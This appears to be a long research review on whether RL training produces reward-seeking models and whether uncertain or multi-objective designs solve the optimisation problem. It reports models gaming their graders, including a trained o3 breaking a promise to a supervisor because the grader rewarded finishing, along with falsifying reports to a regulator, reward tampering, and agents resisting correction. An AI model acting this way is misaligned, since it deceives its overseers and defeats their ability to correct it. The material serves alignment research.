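Varied training might not prevent this, even though it makes a model learn many different things, because variety may favour whatever works on every task. If training covers 1,000 kinds of task and only a few involve databases, it can reinforce a trick for speeding up database queries only on those few, but it can reinforce the habit of asking "what will the grader check?" on all 1,000.

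Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes this argument about any single goal that applies in every context. It covers both reward-seekers and schemers, which pursue reward only to protect some long-term goal. A schemer also has to think that reward serves its long-term goal, and would change course if reward didn't. The model may never use that thought in training, so the thought could fade and leave a plain reward-seeker.

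A mathematical version appears in *Physics of RL*, a post that models reinforcement learning as a race. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins the race in two situations:

- It starts out more successful, and the direct approach catches up too slowly.
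- It starts out no better but improves much faster.

When a model trains in many environments, what it learns in one also carries over to others. Suppose 10% of what it learns about reward-seeking in one environment carries over to each of the others, but only 1% of what it learns about solving tasks directly. With 100 environments, reward-seeking improves 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as fast as it would in one environment alone, while direct skills improve about twice as fast.

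The post's main result is a scaling law. Reward-seeking can still take over if it is rarer at the start of training, but this requires more distinct environments. On a log-log plot, the boundary between runs where it takes over and runs where it doesn't is roughly a straight line, so the number of environments needed is approximately a power of the initial probability of reward-seeking.

A simplified calculation shows how such a law can arise. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward, and Δ the resulting gain in its success rate. Basic reinforcement learning raises the log-odds of p at a rate proportional to p(1 − p)Δ, since a rare strategy has few chances to earn reward. Suppose N environments all push the same general tendency, at learning speed k, and G is the total advantage built up over time (the sum of Δ over the training so far). While p is small,

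1/p ≈ 1/p₀ − kNG

where p₀ is the starting probability. Reward-seeking takes over if kNG gets close to 1/p₀ before direct skills catch up and the advantage disappears. The number of environments needed is then about 1/(kGp₀). If kG is 10, a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 requires about 100 environments, and 1 in 100,000 requires about 10,000.

Using more environments has the same effect in this calculation when the total amount of training is fixed. With ten times as many environments, the general tendency to seek reward is reinforced just as much overall, but each direct skill gets a tenth of the practice. The advantage of reward-seeking therefore lasts about ten times as long.

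The starting probability of reward-seeking depends on what developers do before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer process, in which training amplifies the tendencies a model already has. If developers made reward-seeking rarer at the start, it would take a greater variety of environments for reward-seeking to take over. But in the simplified calculation, ten times as many environments could cancel a tenfold reduction.

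*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking still increased with the variety of environments if it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. The argument depends mostly on those two conditions, and the post presents the result as a hypothesis to test. The simulations also assume that learning to solve a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward, which the post calls unrealistic.

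Commenters raised two further problems. First, thinking about the grader takes effort, so if a reward-seeker relies on the same direct skills as any other model, improving those skills may help more. Second, unobjectionable general skills such as arithmetic are also useful in many environments, so varied training should strengthen them as well as reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework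 on several training set-ups and models. If developers can measure which pressure spreads an unwanted trait, they can try to remove that pressure instead of penalising the behaviour afterwards.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gave models false beliefs that put the grader in conflict with other people.

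The researchers trained each model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one version, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer the opposite. The researchers trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so that the model can't just imitate an example.

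The conflict is necessary because a belief about one party can affect beliefs about another. If a model learns only that graders like single quotation marks, it may conclude that users like them too and use them to please the users. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, user wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, user wants f)

R is how often the model's code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

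They applied the test to four stages of a single reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The features were three harmless choices of coding style. Besides the choices preferred by the grader and users, the documents described those favored by OpenAI's leadership and by an invented European law. To test every pair of parties, they trained 36 separate copies of the model for each stage.

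The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew during the run. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

Højmark and colleagues then gave the model a more important choice. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it couldn't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

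| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. An ordinary honesty test could therefore have made the late version look either more or less honest than the early one. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs software tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar change between the early and late versions.

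To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though on three of the four coding tests the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flawed rewards. Its average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. In Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

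Measurements of Claude models suggest that o3 is not an isolated case. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell.

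*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or training may produce reward-seeking only under certain conditions.

Neither study tests the claim about variety. The o3 versions differ in how much training they received, so the results show that reward-seeking increased with more training, but not whether it increases with more kinds of task. A direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same time, some on a narrow mixture of tasks and others on a wide one, then measure each copy's gap.

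### Failures without a consistent goal

Models may also fail without pursuing any goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much varies between attempts. They used the standard decomposition

error = bias² + variance

and defined incoherence as variance divided by error. Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model tries four times.

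| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 10, 16, 16 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 0.5 |
| 7, 7, 13, 13 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, all leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025. They answered science and general knowledge questions, fixed software and took safety tests. On all these tasks, their errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Incoherence rose especially sharply when a model spontaneously reasoned for longer than usual on the same problem. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence, but that is difficult when an agent's actions can't be undone.

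Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors were not reliably more coherent. On hard tasks, incoherence stayed the same or increased with size. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimisation algorithm step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it reliably.

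Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a paperclip maximiser would be less likely, but the model wouldn't necessarily have kept all the goals it was trained on. They also argue that research on badly specified rewards becomes relatively more important, because those rewards produce the systematic part of the error.

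A high incoherence score doesn't rule out single-minded behaviour within each attempt. A model that should divide 10 units equally between goods A and B might give everything to A in half its attempts and everything to B in the other half. Its average would be the correct 5–5 split, so all of its error would be variance and its incoherence would be 1, even though every attempt ends at an extreme. A reward-seeking model that guesses differently each time about what its grader rewards would also look incoherent when judged against the real task. The measure also needs a well-defined right answer, so it is hard to apply to open-ended goals.

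### Can training preserve several goals?

The most direct way to give a model many good goals is to reward many good traits. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built realistic situations in health, science, education and other fields, and used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness, risk awareness and corrigibility. The improvements carried over to situations outside the training data.

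This is evidence that varied rewards don't always teach something narrow or harmful. But a model that had learned to please graders would also do well on new tests if it recognised them as tests. Højmark and colleagues gave o3 contrasting beliefs about its grader. Doing the same with the trained model would show how much its truthfulness depends on expecting to be rewarded for it.

Selection can also maintain a mixture of goals. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a population of copies of an agent, such as all the running instances of one model family. Each copy chooses between completing its task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, all copies face the same circumstances, which reward only one of these choices. A population that always makes the same choice dies out the first time circumstances favour the other.

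Suppose circumstances favour the task in 70% of generations, each successful copy leaves three copies, and each unsuccessful copy leaves none.

| Share of copies that complete the task | Average number of copies left by each copy | Typical long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.10 | Dies out |
| 90% | 1.98 | 1.40 times |
| 70% | 1.74 | 1.63 times |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 times |

The population that always completes its task has the best average, but it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving 20 generations. The population that divides 70–30 grows fastest in the long run. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, so it would favour the first population and drive out rule-following. To preserve both goals, developers would have to discard whole lines of models that neglected either one.

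Even this protection fails if the agents can tell from their situation whether people will reward the task or the rule. The most successful population then switches between the two as the reward changes. Its agents no longer need to value either, because predicting the reward is enough.

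## Is the optimisation problem solved or only moved?

Most of these designs move the problem instead of removing it. Designers no longer have to write one exact objective, but they do have to choose a prior, a set of weights or a rule for combining candidates, and a mistake there can lead to the same extreme outcomes. Moving the problem is still progress if the new task is easier, or if mistakes in it do less harm. The general objection runs as follows:

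1. An agent whose preferences satisfy four standard axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of one utility function.
2. Extra terms and uncertainty change which function that is, but there is still only one.
3. If the function is even slightly wrong, a powerful enough optimiser will find an outcome that scores very well and that people would hate.
4. Designers can't get the function exactly right, whether they write it directly or build it from a prior and a list of candidates.
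5. Uncertain and many-sided objectives therefore leave designers with the problem they started with.

### The four axioms and the designs that break them

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind the first step. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability. The axioms in the table follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022).

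| Axiom | What it requires | A design that breaks it | What designers must then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good | Incomplete preferences | Which unranked option to take |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | A parliament that votes on pairs | Which pair comes first |
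| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Strict priority | Which goal ranks highest |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better | Best worst case | Which candidates count, and on what scale |

Strict priority between goals breaks continuity because no gain on a lower goal can make up for added risk to the top one. Suppose an assistant puts obedience first. It prefers obeying and finishing 10 tasks to obeying and finishing 5, and ranks disobeying last. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good as the middle one. But a lottery with any chance of disobedience is worse than obeying and finishing 5 tasks for certain, and a lottery with no such chance guarantees 10 tasks, which is better.

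The worst-case rule violates the independence axiom. If one candidate objective scores plan A at 10 and plan B at 0, and a second does the reverse, both plans have a worst score of 0 and the rule ranks them equally. The axiom then implies that a coin toss between A and B is no better than B alone. But the toss has an expected score of 5 under each objective, so the rule ranks it above both plans.

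An agent to which the theorem doesn't apply won't necessarily balance its goals. Suppose it has two utility functions, one ranking A over B over C and the other ranking them in reverse. One rule for incomplete preferences allows any option that at least one function ranks first, so it allows the extremes A and C but excludes the compromise B. A looser rule excludes an option only if every function prefers the same alternative to it, so it allows all three options but doesn't favour B.

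### Acting as if maximising

The theorem also doesn't fully support the objection, because an agent can have preferences that fit a utility function without searching for ways to increase it. Jobst Heitzig, who works on agents that don't optimise, makes this point in the comments on *My lab's small AI safety agenda*. Any program that returns one answer to each input behaves like a maximiser of a function that scores that answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, so even a harmless vending machine counts as a maximiser in this sense.

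The danger must therefore come from the search and from what it rewards. Heitzig proposes letting an agent learn any policy whose expected total reward falls within a given interval, say 90 to 100. He also sets the required probability of success well below 100%, because an agent that had to be as certain as possible would be optimising again.

A commenter replied that mismatched goals are the real problem. An agent might turn 10% of the world into paperclips and fill the rest with other things nobody wanted, which the commenter thought would leave people no better off than a true maximiser would. Heitzig answered that people might survive the loss of 10% of the world, but not the loss of all of it. His answer works only if the agent leaves the other 90% alone, and setting an interval for one quantity doesn't ensure that.

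### Do complicated functions have better extremes?

*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema* argues that almost any function short enough to be practical gives some strange world a higher score than one that contains human civilisation. If an AI maximises the probability that a glass is full of water, its best plan might be to take over the galaxy, find the safest location and build a megastructure around the glass. If the goal covers only the next five minutes, the AI might destroy everything nearby that could interfere. If a rule limits the AI's planning time, the AI might copy its own code without the limit.

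A longer function can exclude these plans, but it also has more terms that could be wrong, and one wrong term may be enough to make it fail. If each term independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 90% for 10 terms, 37% for 100, and 0.004% for 1,000.

This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats every mistake as fatal. A slightly wrong weight on a good with diminishing returns changes the best plan only a little. In the comments, the writer also conceded that an AI often couldn't reach the exact maximum, and that the danger arises when it can bring about bad outcomes that score highly. The post supports its claim about "most functions" with examples, which show how easily extremes arise but not how common they are among objectives that developers would use.

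### When a wrong objective leads to catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues replace the examples with a theorem. They define catastrophe by comparing two robots that know nothing about what people want. One acts on the output of a random neural network, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises the score that a random network gives to what it sees, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. A catastrophe is any result worse than a chosen threshold between the results of these two robots.

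The threshold enters their formula for the least information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain, which is d/p bits. As before, p is the highest chance of bringing about any one outcome named in advance, and

d = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

Here v is the threshold and q is the second robot's average result plus an allowance for variation. If v is 0.5 and q is 0.001, d is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers must supply at least 4 million bits. A person's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 4 million comparisons. If p is one in a billion, they would need at least 4 billion.

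If designers supply k bits of information about their preferences, any objective computed from those bits contains at most k bits about what they want. This applies to an average over a million candidate objectives as well as to a single formula, so a mixture can't meet the requirement just by being complex.

Besides assuming that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, the theorem also assumes that knowing which outcomes are achievable doesn't help predict which are good. It covers only objectives that score outcomes, so it doesn't apply to systems that imitate people's actions. It also requires designers to fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, which excludes agents that keep asking questions and learning from corrections. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such updating would prevent a catastrophe.

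They also prove that some level of optimisation makes even a poorly informed proxy useful, but the proof doesn't identify that level. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation is too much, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on it. It adds that a trained model would not pursue even a perfect objective exactly, because models have limited capacity, training data are incomplete, and training stops before it finds the best solution. For instance, a model that learns to recognise insects from nature photographs may rely partly on the leaves behind them.

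### The price of agreeing on many objectives

Supplying more information has a cost, which Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, measures in messages. The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about the task. The agents exchange messages until, for every objective, their estimates of its value differ by at most ε with a probability above 1 − δ. They are perfectly rational, want to agree and have unlimited computing power. Even so, in the worst case they need a number of bits that grows at least as fast as

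M × N² × log(1/ε)

To prove this, Nayebi supposes that each agent knows one whole number between 1 and 2ⁿ, and the objective is the sum of all the numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. If one agent sends another t bits, their chance of agreeing is at most 2ε × 2ᵗ, so they need at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 5.6 bits for each pair of agents and each objective.

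| Objectives | Agents | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 5,600 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 28 million |
| 2¹⁰⁰ (one for each combination of 100 yes-or-no facts) | 2 | 7 × 10³⁰ |

A thousand objectives would therefore be manageable by this measure, and the bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is astronomical. The number of possible states of the task, D, is a more practical obstacle. For two agents and one objective, Nayebi's procedure needs a number of messages that grows with D + 1/(ε²δ²), and thirty yes-or-no facts already give about a billion states. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* describes later lower bounds that also grow with D, and concludes that no reward function is safe from exploitation in every rare case. Agents with limited computing power need far more resources still.

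Nayebi's bounds describe the hardest cases, while Marklund and colleagues' theorem concerns average results under strong assumptions. Together they suggest that a short objective may contain too little information to be safe, and a complete one may be impractical to convey.

### The prior, the weights and the list of candidates

Choosing a prior over objectives can be a hidden way of choosing their weights. Suppose a designer gives 60% probability to the view that only food matters and 40% to the view that only water matters, with diminishing returns in both cases. The average score is 0.6√f + 0.4√w, with the probabilities acting as weights. This is one fifth of 3√f + 2√w, so the agent buys the same 6.9 units of food and 3.1 of water as before.

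Leaving a good off the list of candidates is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and Demski's doubts about realisability apply to such omissions. Changing a candidate's units has the same effect as changing its probability.

Correcting one of these numbers can also shift the optimisation pressure to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model that favours long answers, and applied a common correction, subtracting points for length. The table compares training with no length penalty and with the strongest one.

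| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. A likely reason is that shorter answers leave out expressions of doubt. Multiple-choice scores stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those scores and answer length would have concluded that the penalty had succeeded.

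### Tampering with the score

A computer has to calculate the score and store it somewhere, and a capable agent might change that computer instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats the reward function as a program that the agent could rewrite. Making the program more complicated gives no extra protection. Even if it averages 1,000 candidate objectives with 50 terms each, it outputs one number. If honest work earns 0.8 out of 1, an agent that can overwrite that number in memory can get 1 instead.

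Standard reinforcement learning theory places the source of the reward outside the agent's environment, so the agent cannot tamper with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that for a generalist agent acting in the real world, the computer that holds the reward is part of the environment. The policy with the highest long-term reward is then one that takes control of that computer.

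Learning the objective from rewards doesn't remove the difficulty. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward and has to work out what pleased people. Suppose it has just tidied a room. People may want tidy rooms, or they may want the agent to receive high rewards. Both explanations predict every reward the agent gets for tidying, so those rewards never make the second less likely. If tidying is worth 6 under either explanation, and tampering with its rewards is worth 10 under the second and nothing under the first, the agent tampers if its prior gives the second a probability above 60%.

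Agents that are supposed to learn their objective can also interfere with that learning. In a hypothetical case from the 2019 work, an agent must learn whether people want rocks or diamonds. It discovers that it can get more reward by changing its own reward function and preventing anyone from correcting it.

Experiments have produced a mild form of this behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a study that trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, though nobody had trained them to. They did so less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not stop it completely. The series of tasks was artificial, so the rate under normal development could be very different.

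One remedy for tampering is an agent that judges every possible future by its current reward function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises proofs that such an agent has no incentive to tamper, because rewriting the function wouldn't make the future any better as judged by the current function. But this brings back the problem of correction, because the same reasoning gives the agent a motive to resist people who want to correct the function. The agent that wanted exactly 100 paperclips had this motive when people planned to ask for 200.

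### Values that can't be compared

All of this assumes that there is a right utility function to find. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) concludes that, if so, uncertainty over utility functions is the wrong kind of uncertainty. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function and represents doubt only about which one. If the person has none, more evidence won't correct that assumption.

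Keeping values separate only postpones the difficulty, because the system eventually has to act. A content moderation system that balances free expression against users' safety must either remove a post or leave it up. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time, but asking is impractical for millions of posts. A higher-level rule for settling such conflicts would express a value that people also dispute.

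How much this matters depends on why the values seem incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four views, which Jean-Paul Sartre's example of choosing between caring for an ailing mother and joining the Free French can illustrate:

- One option is better or they are equally good, but it is hard to know which.
- It is vague whether either option is better.
- Nobody can compare the two at all.
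- The options are "on a par", which means that people can compare them although neither is better and they aren't equal.

On the first view, probabilities over utility functions are the right tool. On the last two, Spizzirri's objection holds, but an arbitrary choice may do no harm, because if neither option is better, a more accurate objective would not have led to a better decision. However, unranked options can include extreme ones, such as spending the whole budget on food, so designers need grounds for excluding those even if they can't rank the moderate options.

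Spizzirri objects most strongly to objectives that stop changing, because AI systems alter the world those objectives were meant for. For example, developers might train an assistant to get people's consent before it acts. If users come to trust it so much that they approve almost anything, their approval no longer protects them. Regular retraining reduces this problem, but the objective stays fixed between updates. Spizzirri accepts that this is often adequate for limited tools that people supervise, but thinks more autonomous systems would need values that develop through continual interaction. It is still unclear whether anyone can build such a system.

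### When moving the problem is progress

The best reply to the general objection is that engineers often make progress by replacing a hard problem with an easier one. Encryption, for example, still requires keeping a secret, but a short key is much easier to hide than a long message.

A broad prior can be easier to write than an exact objective. AssistanceZero's building game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so identifying one takes over 1,300 bits. The designers didn't have to supply those bits in advance, because the assistant could consider any arrangement of blocks and the person revealed the plan while building. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues doesn't cover this kind of continual updating. Such updating still requires the learning procedure Christiano asked for, one that would reach the right answer with unlimited data.

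Mistakes in a prior can also do less harm than mistakes in a fixed objective, because the agent can correct them as it learns. Suppose a designer sets the odds of the right candidate objective at a tenth of what they should be. If each observation is twice as likely under that candidate as under its rivals, between three and four extra observations make up for the error. A tenfold error in a fixed weight is permanent, as in the example where the agent bought 9.8 units of water and 0.2 of food. The advantage disappears if the right candidate starts with a probability of zero, or if the agent does something irreversible before it has learned enough.

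The shape of an objective can also reduce the loss from errors. If the true value is 3√f + 2√w, the best plan scores 11.4. A designer who swaps the two weights but keeps the square roots gets a plan that scores 10.5, a loss of 8%. One who has the weights right but leaves out the square roots gets 10 units of food and no water, which scores 9.5, a loss of 17%. In this example, knowing that returns diminish matters more than knowing the exact weights, and is probably easier to find out.

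### A test for telling the two cases apart

Whether a design has solved part of the problem or only moved it is partly a matter of measurement. A practical test has four steps:

1. List what the designers now have to get right.
2. Introduce a realistic error in each of those things, let the system optimise hard, and compare the damage with that from a similar error in the old design.
3. Look for new problems in the behaviour of the optimised system, including ones that the design was never meant to address.
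4. Repeat the measurements with a more capable system.

The design is progress if it reduces the damage without creating a new problem that cancels the gain, and if this remains true as the AI becomes more capable. If similar damage appears somewhere else, the problem has only moved.

The third step has to use the optimised system's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the problem, even if the testers know the true reward of every answer. Their four example cases differ only in the original language model and give identical test results. After training, one case is a clean success, one has a harmful side effect smaller than the gain, one replaces the old flaw with another and one corrects too much. None of the 30 publications they surveyed reported enough to show a clean success. Their own test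 can detect problems only in features that someone thought to measure.

Nayebi's ranked safety goals suit the test because their requirements are explicit. Designers have to define deference, preservation of the off switch, truthfulness and low impact. They must also set large enough gaps between the weights and limit the task score. They don't have to describe all human values, so the design does well on the first step of the test.

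The second step gives a mostly good result, because the chance of a safety failure in one round grows only in proportion to the errors in the learned goals, as long as the task score stays within its limit. In the earlier example, acting without approval loses 22 points and gains at most 19 when the task score stays between −1 and 1. If the score could range from −3 to 3, the possible gain would rise to 23 and the guarantee would fail. Designers can easily prevent this by capping scores at the limit.

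The third step requires a trained system, but the design shows where to look. The assistant waits for approval, so a flaw in its task objective would appear as a bad plan that a person might accept. Instead of describing good outcomes in advance, people must now recognise bad proposals. This is easier for a short change to a program, and much harder for a plan too long or technical for anyone to follow. The truthfulness goal helps, but a plan can be bad even if every statement about it is true.

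Greater capability makes such plans more likely, so the fourth step is the least favourable. The guarantee for many rounds also requires an agent that cares very little about the future. According to *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, no method can verify the safety of every possible agent over unlimited time, but efficient checks exist for any fixed number of steps. Nayebi therefore recommends repeating short checks. The paper leaves open how well the ranked goals would work in current language models.
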